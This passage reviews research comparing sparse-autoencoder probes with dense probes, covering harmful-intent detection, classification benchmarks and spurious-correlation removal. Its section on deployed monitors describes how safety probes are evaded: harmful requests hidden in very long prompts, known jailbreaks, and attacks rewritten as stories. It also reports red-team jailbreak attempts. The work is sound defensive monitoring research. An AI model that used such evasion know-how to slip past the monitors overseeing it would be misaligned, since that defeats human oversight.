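**Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts.** In that case, a sparse probe could not detect it well even with a perfect SAE, while a dense probe could combine many small contributions. Smith and colleagues would consider this a basic problem for SAEs, since people want to detect such concepts. Alternatively, "harmful" may be a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labeling rules. Smith and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with how well the linear probe generalized to other datasets.

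**The SAE's latents may be unclean.** A latent that mostly tracks violence might also activate on something unrelated, or fail to activate on some violent prompts. The gain from fine-tuning fits this explanation, and so does a later experiment with artificial activations built from known concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on some combinations of these concepts and found that they failed on new combinations.

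The researchers then tested whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was at fault. The encoder computes the code in a single pass, which is fast but approximate, so they tried a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each activation. This algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it didn't close the gap when given the SAE's dictionary, because many of that dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. A better encoder alone would therefore not have closed the gap in these experiments.

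**The dictionary may be missing some directions**, in which case the probe would have to approximate them with the available latents. The loss on reconstructions is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because it persists even when the probe can use every latent.

**Spurious patterns may have latents too.** A latent for question marks can be just as clean as a latent for violence. If both predict the label in the training data, limiting the number of latents does not favor the right one. A person could read the chosen latents and remove the suspicious ones, but the team had in effect already removed such patterns by cleaning the data, which also helped the dense probe.

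Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. Better training might fix unclean latents and missing directions, but a concept that doesn't break down into a few parts would be a limit on the whole approach. Their data can't show how much each cause contributed, although the reconstruction test shows that lost information is at least part of the problem.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes should not be fully reliable. When a model packs many concepts into few dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can become curved in the activations. They estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model has a few thousand. These rough estimates leave out constant factors and apply to recovering every concept. A single label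 such as "harmful" can be much easier to detect, which may be why the DeepMind probe showed no sign of the problem.

### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

Marks objected that sparse probing is the wrong way to test SAEs. He thought that even if an SAE perfectly broke down a model's activations into concepts people understand, sparse probes on its latents might not generalize much better than dense probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis might have been true, but it isn't about SAEs or even about neural networks. He valued the negative result, but took it as evidence about interpretability in general, on a task where he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help.

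Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the study, replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs. He argued that if SAEs are justified by their practical value, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He could have accepted a narrow loss, but the large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

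A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues offered another defense of SAEs, suggesting that the model may represent harm slightly differently from how the dataset's labels define it. An SAE that captured the model's representation exactly would then describe the model better than a dense probe fitted to the labels, but it would still be worse at detecting harm as the labels define it.

Marks's objection is strong against the sparse-probe results, but it doesn't apply to the reconstruction test. A perfect SAE, as he describes it, leaves nothing out, so a dense probe using its reconstructions should lose nothing. With the actual SAEs the probe lost 0.048, which is a defect of these SAEs whatever one thinks about sparsity and generalization.

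### Other tests on unfamiliar data

Dense probes don't always transfer so well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied "answerability," or whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched Gemma 2's Gemma Scope SAEs for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On SQuAD itself, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and a dense probe about 0.9.

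The ranking was much less stable on other datasets. At layer 31, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations, which were unanswerable if they contained an undefined variable. A few of the top latents did well on questions about the ages of famous and unknown people, but the dense probe did badly. The latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Adding latents improved results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

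At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well on the equations, the celebrity questions and the yes-or-no questions, but the standard method of choosing latents, in this case a search on SQuAD, had missed them. This is more hopeful for SAEs than if the dictionary had lacked useful latents, but it doesn't yet help in practice, because someone who needs labeled examples from the new domain to find the right latent could also use them to train a dense probe.

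Better training has narrowed the gap somewhat. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a fault called feature absorption. For example, a latent for "words starting with S" may stop responding to short words because a more specific latent responds to them instead. The researchers attribute this to words that often occur together, which let an SAE use fewer active latents by merging concepts. To break up these combinations, they replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before computing the activations used for training.

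This raised the average AUROC on eight OOD datasets by 1.48% for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Probes on the raw activations still did better. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, fewer than two per dimension of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, so the gain might differ for SAEs of the usual size.

How a probe combines information from different tokens can also affect which type of probe performs better. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), SAE probes beat raw-activation probes when they used each latent's highest value across the text. Raw-activation probes improved significantly when the model first read a prompt about the task, especially with little training data or on out-of-distribution data. Smith and colleagues gained little from using the highest value. They suspect that Gemma gathers information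 about harm at the end of the user's turn, which left less to gain from searching the rest of the prompt.

### Probes as monitors in deployed models

Probes are attractive as monitors because they need very little compute. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on synthetic conversations generalized to real ones and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored, with almost no extra compute.

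Anthropic then built a monitoring system around such a probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that needs more computation, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. A false alarm from the first probe only triggers the second check, so that probe can be oversensitive. In a trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the computation needed to have a language model check every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of the target questions.

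Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, but its training is more elaborate than in the DeepMind experiment. The probe averages scores over a sliding window of tokens, so a single odd token can't set off an alarm, and its training gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the classification. They found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up different signals, which is why combining them worked better than using either alone.

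Plain probes did worse in a Google DeepMind study. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts, with its scores averaged over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks.

The monitor fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose that 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each, and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around them score −1 each. The average is almost −1. If the monitor instead averages over every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, it gets +10. A nonlinear probe built on this idea missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks and 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, without any training on long prompts. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly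 rewrite programs and keeps the best-scoring ones, found another design with a similar overall error rate.

The better probes had error rates close to those of prompted versions of Gemini 2.5, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that these methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. The probe they selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

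Probes can also fail on short, plainly worded requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models and got accuracies above 98% on familiar data, but accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench requests and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. It also flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another unfamiliar dataset. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because the probe must have scored those harmless prompts as more likely to be harmful than every HarmBench request.

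To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmful requests innocent while keeping the rest of the wording, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread." The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions, but rephrasing them removed most of the false alarms. A simple word-counting classifier did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that surface word patterns were enough to do well on that data.

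These results seem to contradict the DeepMind experiment, which used some of the same datasets. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Smith and colleagues cleaned up formatting differences and trained on disguised harmful requests and on harmless prompts that contained harmful text, so spotting harmful words would not have worked during training. Wang and colleagues trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, as earlier studies had done, and mainly used the last token at the last layer. Nobody has changed these choices one at a time to see which matters most, but Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design.

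A probe with a high AUROC can also fail in deployment, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while a monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. If an update to the model adds 1 to every probe score, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold catches many more harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checks on ranking missed most of the updates that damaged a probe. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts, at the threshold in use, caught most of these updates.

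*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result. Probes for harmful requests kept about the same AUROC when the researchers moved them from a base model to two models derived from it, in each of four model families. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The DeepMind experiment reported only AUROC, so its near-perfect score doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise in use.

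Kramár and colleagues did not test SAE probes, so it remains unclear whether SAEs would have helped with the shifts that made a plain linear probe fail. One deployment suggests that SAEs sometimes help with such shifts. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, had to train the probes on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy. On real messages, its SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed them.

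Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE was also smaller relative to the model, its probes labeled individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the data was in Japanese. On English data alone, the raw-activation probes did better. The SAE probe was a random forest, which is a nonlinear classifier, and it wasn't limited to a few latents, so its success doesn't support the original hypothesis about sparse probes. A small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe at marking the exact extent of each item and beat it when partial matches counted.

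## A comparison across 113 classification datasets

The harmful-intent experiment covered one concept, and its dense probe was so accurate that an SAE could not improve on it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with dense probes on 113 datasets, under training conditions chosen to be hard for dense probes. SAE probes did not improve performance on average in any of those conditions. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the harmful-intent study, so the two negative results don't come from independent groups.

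### The datasets and the classifiers

The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. In the main experiments, every classifier takes as input Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations at the last token.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers ranked latents by mean difference, as in the harmful-intent study. They kept the top 16 or 128 and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them, with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

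All five baselines used raw activations. One was an ordinary dense probe, a logistic regression on the whole activation vector. The others were a regression on a compressed version of the vector, a nearest-neighbor classifier, a set of decision trees and a small neural network.

In preliminary tests with plenty of data, SAE probes improved as they used more latents, and SAEs with more latents active at once made better probes. If sparsity itself were helping, one would expect the opposite. The researchers picked the SAEs with the most active latents for the main experiments. They based this choice on test scores, which slightly favors the SAEs, but they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept spread over many latents at layer 20 might need only a few at another layer, and a badly chosen layer probably hurts a sparse probe more than a dense one.

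### Four conditions that might favor an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAE probes to win when clean data was plentiful, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They looked for conditions in which starting from meaningful concepts might make up for that loss.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Why an SAE might help |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | The number of training examples, from 1,024 down to 2 | A dense probe has so many weights that many different directions fit a few examples perfectly. If one latent already tracks the concept, a few examples might be enough to find it. |
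| Class imbalance | The share of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | The rarer class has few examples, so the same argument applies. |
| Label noise | The share of training labels flipped at random, up to half | A probe with few latents has less freedom to fit the wrong labels. |
| Covariate shift | The kind of text in the test data, while the question stays the same | A latent for a concept should respond to it in any kind of text. |

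These arguments don't account for how the latents are selected. Choosing 16 from 131,000 also fits the data, and with only ten examples, some latents will separate the two classes by chance.

Scarce, imbalanced data is common in safety work, where a developer who wants to catch a rare kind of misbehavior may have a few confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the extreme case of one to ten positive examples. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and all the available negatives. For their five best probes, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 at detecting spam and by 0.055 at detecting dishonest answers. Training on all the negatives is therefore a simple way to reduce the problem that SAEs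 were supposed to help with, at least when negatives are plentiful.

### The "quiver of arrows" test

With several SAEs and several settings for each, a researcher can easily find an SAE probe that beats the baseline by luck. Suppose a baseline and ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the limited size of the test set adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.02. All eleven are equally likely to score highest, so an SAE probe will win ten times out of eleven. The best SAE probe will score about 0.83 on average. A researcher who reported that score would be claiming a gain of 0.03 that doesn't exist.

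Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by asking what someone would gain from having SAE probes available without being able to see the test scores. They call the set of available methods a quiver and each method an arrow. The test has four steps:

1. Train all the baselines and score them on validation data, which are labeled examples held back from training.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation score and record its test score.
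3. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick the method with the highest validation score again, and record its test score.
4. Subtract the test score in step 2 from the one in step 3.

Here is an example with made-up scores.

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SAE probe A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SAE probe B | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SAE probe C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A researcher who chose by test score would pick probe A and report a gain of 0.03, but the validation scores gave no reason to pick it. A researcher who chose by validation score would pick probe B and get 0.78, which is 0.02 worse than the 0.80 they would get from the dense probe if they had no SAE probes.

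The researchers had made this mistake themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall taking the highest test score and being excited that SAEs were winning on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

The quiver test somewhat penalizes larger sets of methods, because each added SAE probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. With very few training examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probe, so the results for the smallest datasets depend partly on that rule. Neither problem explains the overall result, because logistic regression also had a higher average score than SAE probes when the researchers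 compared them directly.

### What the comparison found

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulty, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. On the other 99 datasets the choice didn't change, so the test scores were identical.

With little data or unbalanced classes, the procedure selected SAE probes more often, on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still didn't improve at any setting. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but the validation scores didn't identify them reliably enough to raise the average.

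The quiver test doesn't work with label noise, because the validation labels are as unreliable as the training labels. The researchers instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

They also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression under covariate shift, using eight datasets. For some, they translated the test texts into another language. For others, they altered people's names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, or used a harder version of an existing benchmark. The SAE probes often did worse, which is consistent with the harmful-intent study.

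Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of SAE, covering standard conditions, little data, class imbalance and label noise. They again found no average advantage. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat older ones on SAEBench's sparse-probing task but beat them only marginally on the 113 datasets. A developer who looked only at SAEBench would have overestimated the improvement.

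### A "living room" latent that worked only in English

One dataset labels sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room." A language model described one of the SAE's latents as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments." Used alone as a classifier, this latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64.

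They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description was accurate for English text, but the latent was much narrower than the description suggested.

Before trying this explanation, the researchers had suspected that SAE probes were relying on latents for spurious patterns. To test that, they took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment, but didn't help with identifying politicians. Even where it helped, the gain was much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

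The experiment comes close to the version of sparse probing that Marks said he would accept, except that a language model chose the latents instead of a person. This approach helped only a little. Oddly, the latent that the model judged least relevant to living rooms, described as responding to laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 on the French sentences, slightly above the "living room" latent. The researchers didn't find out why, but they suggest that the description may be poor or that the test data may contain a spurious pattern.

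### How a weak baseline produced an apparent win

An earlier result from Anthropic was more encouraging. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value in the prompt. On synthetic prompts, classifiers using SAE latents did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better.

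The SAE classifier had its clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or written in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. So SAE latents can sometimes carry over between languages, unlike in the "living room" example. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on extra biology text, and their classifier could use many latents.

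Raw activations did slightly better, however, on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents, so the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture evidently contained much of the information about harm.

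Kantamneni and colleagues give two possible reasons why they did not find the same advantage. Bricken and colleagues had one training task, which might be among the few that favor SAEs, and they compared max-pooled latents with max-pooled raw activations, which may be a weak baseline. A latent's maximum shows how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the prompt, but a single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning. Taking each number's maximum separately can also combine values from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

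A better baseline would learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues built one with attention pooling, which learns two directions, q and v. For a text whose tokens have activations x₁, x₂, and so on, the weight on token t is

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / (exp(x₁·q) + exp(x₂·q) + …)

and the classifier's score is

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + …

The direction q determines how much each token counts, and v determines whether it counts for or against the concept. Suppose a three-token message has an insult in the middle. The values of x·q are 0, 4 and 0, and the values of x·v are −1, 3 and −1. The weights are then about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and the score is about 2.9. A classifier that applied v only to the last token would score the message −1 and miss the insult.

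The researchers tested these methods on a random selection of their datasets.

| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets where an SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last comparison, validation scores decided which version of each method to use.

Max-pooling made SAE probes look far more competitive, but much of the improvement came from using the whole text while the baseline used only the last token. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the better max-pooled SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.722 for the last-token baseline and 0.812 for a baseline that used attention pooling across the whole text.

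The percentages represent only a few datasets. The paper describes selecting 60 datasets, but its table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The stronger baseline therefore seems to have removed five of nine wins. These counts are enough to show that the choice of baseline matters, but too small to estimate precisely how often SAEs win.

The comparison was also not fully symmetrical, because only the baseline used attention pooling. Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but they did not test it. The technique was not yet standard. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes Kantamneni and colleagues' probe as the earliest known of its kind.

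### A positive result with a different method

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They studied mainly safety-related tasks, such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic messages, with three Gemma 2 models. Their method sums each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, then replaces the sum with 1 if it is above 1 and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then classifies the text using all of these ones and zeros.

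The SAE classifiers usually had higher F1 scores than both baselines, which were a probe on the last token's raw activation and a word-counting classifier. The F1 score penalizes both misses and false alarms. On toxic messages in several languages, the SAE classifiers scored 0.85–0.90 and the raw-activation probes 0.80–0.85. The advantage remained when training used only part of the data.

The researchers also tried to predict whether the instruction-following 9B model would answer a question correctly. Latents from the 2B model worked nearly as well as the 9B model's own, which could be useful if a small model has to monitor a larger one. The SAE classifiers generally beat probes on raw activations. But scores fell by about 20% when the researchers changed the information supplied with the question.

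Gallifant and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on English messages lost 15–20% of its F1 score in other languages. On average across transfers between languages, choosing a few latents by their mean difference worked better than using every latent, and the results varied less. All the SAEs came from one family, and the researchers say that SAE performance varies between datasets and needs more testing on unfamiliar kinds of text.

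The study's most important weakness is that its SAE classifier used every token, while the raw-activation baseline used only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues point this out, having found that the same kind of mismatch inflated the SAE win rate in their own experiment. Gallifant and colleagues also left out fine-tuned models because they wanted to compare interpretable methods. That is reasonable for their question, but it means the study doesn't meet Marks's standard for a fair fight.

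Kantamneni and colleagues found that turning their max-pooled latents into ones and zeros made their SAE probes worse. This doesn't refute Gallifant and colleagues, who summed the values instead of taking the maximum and used every latent instead of 128. Like Goodfire's monitor for Rakuten, their classifier wasn't restricted to a few latents. If its advantage is real, it supports using SAE latents as a set of classifier inputs, but not the idea that a handful of them will generalize better.

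### How far baselines explain the disagreement

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the researchers built their baselines. Their main evidence is that the SAE win rate dropped when Kantamneni and colleagues added attention pooling to the baseline within a single study.

They warn against explaining the whole disagreement this way. Both studies pooled SAE latents across tokens, so pooling alone doesn't distinguish them. They also differed in how they chose latents, which tasks they used and how they trained their classifiers. The mismatch between a pooled SAE and a last-token baseline is still the most obvious explanation, because it is known to favor the SAE. But nobody can tell how much of Gallifant and colleagues' advantage would remain against a stronger baseline until someone runs one on their data.

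Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the pooling, the choice of latents and the classifier while keeping the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort the same. Until someone runs it, they advise anyone who already knows what to detect to start with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. They see a better case for an SAE when people can reuse its latents across many questions or use them to discover something they weren't looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, used latents to find faults in two of their datasets, though they later found the same faults with ordinary probes.

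## Experiments on removing a spurious correlation from a classifier

Most of the SAE classifiers described so far used latents that nobody had examined. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a method that requires a person to examine them. They trained a classifier on data in which gender revealed the correct label, looked through the latents it relied on, and deleted those related to gender. The edited classifier was about as accurate as one trained on unbiased data. A critic later matched this result by deleting words such as "she" from the training texts, which weakened it as evidence that SAEs are useful in practice.

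### The Bias in Bios task

Bias in Bios is a public collection of about 397,000 professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. Marks and colleagues built two datasets from its biographies of professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

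A classifier trained on the ambiguous set can learn to recognize professions, genders or a mixture, and the training labels don't favor any of these. The balanced set shows which one it learned. Profession accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the profession. Gender accuracy is how often it matches the gender, counting "nurse" as "female." Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. An ideal classifier would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender.

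The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It used activations from the next-to-last layer, averaged over the whole biography. After training on the ambiguous set, its accuracy was 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender.

These two numbers reveal how the classifier did on each half of the balanced set. For male professors and female nurses, profession and gender point to the same answer, so the classifier gets both right or both wrong. For female professors and male nurses, it always gets exactly one of them right. If a is the share of correct answers in the first half and d is the profession accuracy in the second half, then

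profession accuracy = (a + d) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − d) / 2

Adding the two equations gives a = 0.619 + 0.874 − 0.5 = 0.993, which makes d about 0.245. The biased classifier was therefore correct for about 99% of the people who fit the pattern, but for only about a quarter of those who didn't.

### How SHIFT works

The method is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps.

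1. **Find the latents the classifier relies on.** The researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set would change if they set each latent to zero.
2. **Have a person judge them.** For each latent, the person looks at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is gone, then decides whether it has anything to do with the task.
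3. **Delete the irrelevant ones** by setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
4. **Retrain the linear probe, if desired**, on the same ambiguous set, with the latents still deleted.

Testing each latent in step 1 separately would take too long, so the researchers approximate the change:

change in loss ≈ −z × (slope of the loss with respect to z)

Here z is the latent's value. If z is 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit that z rises, the slope is −0.3, and deleting the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6. To make this estimate more accurate, the researchers average the slope at ten points between z and zero.

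The researchers had trained SAEs at many places in the model, including the embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Step 1 left 67 latents, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née." They kept another latent that responded to "RN" and "nurse."

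Step 4 helps because deletion also removes some of the information the probe used to predict profession. If the activations contain nothing about gender, profession is the main thing that still predicts the labels, so even a probe trained on the ambiguous set learns to predict profession rather than gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
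| Biased | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels. The concept bottleneck is a baseline that uses no SAE. Someone writes down 20 words related to the task, such as "patient," "surgery," "tenure" and "grant," and the method measures how similar the biography's average activation is to the activation for each word. A linear classifier then uses only those 20 similarities as input. The concept bottleneck did much better than the biased classifier but clearly worse than SHIFT.

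Marks and colleagues also checked how much the person's judgment contributed. Instead of deleting the latents the person chose, they used the gender labels in the balanced set to find and delete the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%. On this task, reading the latents worked at least as well as having the labels. Deleting 55 of the model's own neurons, chosen with the same labels, gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%. The researchers had wanted a person to judge neurons too, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them.

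SHIFT is a test of interpretability even under Marks's strict definition, since it only works if somebody understands what the latents represent.

### Deleting gendered words

The critic removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this probe had a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

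At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Someone with only the ambiguous set could not have measured which layer was better, so the comparison at layer 1 somewhat favors word deletion. But SHIFT benefited similarly, because Marks and colleagues chose their probe's settings partly by how well an oracle performed.

The critic then tried a probe that used only the embeddings of a different model, averaged over the biography, and none of its layers. This is not much more than counting words. Trained on the ambiguous set with the gendered words removed, the probe reached 92.7% accuracy on profession, compared with 89% for the same model's oracle.

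A baseline can beat an "oracle" because the oracle is just another probe, trained on better data but with the gendered words left in, so its accuracy is not an upper limit. SHIFT with retraining had already beaten its own oracle by a tenth of a percentage point. In any limited sample, some gendered words will happen to occur more often with one profession, and the oracle will give them a little weight. Deleting those words removes that source of error. The baseline's result may also be partly due to chance, since the critic reported it for a single random seed.

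The embedding result also shows that separating profession from gender doesn't require anything the model computes in its layers, because both are obvious from the words in the biography. SHIFT itself seems to have worked largely at the embedding. When the critic deleted only the 10 gender latents there, accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Deleting the other 45 gave 84%, with a much lower worst-group accuracy of 58.5%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same thing in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% for the embedding latents and 88% for all of them.

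At the embedding layer, an activation depends only on the token, so deleting a latent for "she" there is almost the same as deleting the word. An SAE that had learned only which words are gendered would have done well on this task.

### Marks's reply

Marks agreed that word deletion matched SHIFT when given the same information. He thought the experiment had still shown that deleting latents didn't leave traces of gender for the retrained probe to pick up again, which could have happened. But the experiment was also meant to show that SHIFT beats simpler methods, and he accepted that it had not.

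He also cautioned that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it would fail on the same harder tasks as word deletion. He therefore warned against defending SHIFT by saying that word deletion will fail on those tasks and that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to. He thought the results without embedding latents were very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and that only tests on other tasks could settle the question.

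The original case for SHIFT rested both on its accuracy and on the data it can do without. Unlike most methods for removing a spurious correlation, it doesn't need labeled examples that break the correlation, such as male nurses labeled as nurses. This would matter most where such examples are unavailable, as may happen when people oversee a model whose faults they can't see.

But word deletion also meets this condition, because the critic trained the probe only on male professors and female nurses, and writing a list of gendered words requires no labels. The concept bottleneck meets it too, so both are legitimate baselines by Marks's own standard for a fair comparison.

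Word deletion does require someone who already suspects that the classifier uses gender. Someone reading latents could discover the problem without suspecting it, which Marks mentions as a smaller advantage of SHIFT. This matters little on this dataset, because anyone who skimmed a few biographies would see that all the nurses were women. In a simple word-counting classifier, "she" and "he" would probably also be among the most predictive words.

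Some automatic methods also look for unknown cues without examining the model's internals. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if statistical tests link it to a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the text's meaning. If the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label, it was using the pattern.

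They tried this on BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Their method confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns, including known shortcuts based on negation and on words the two sentences share. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for these patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to defeat such shortcuts.

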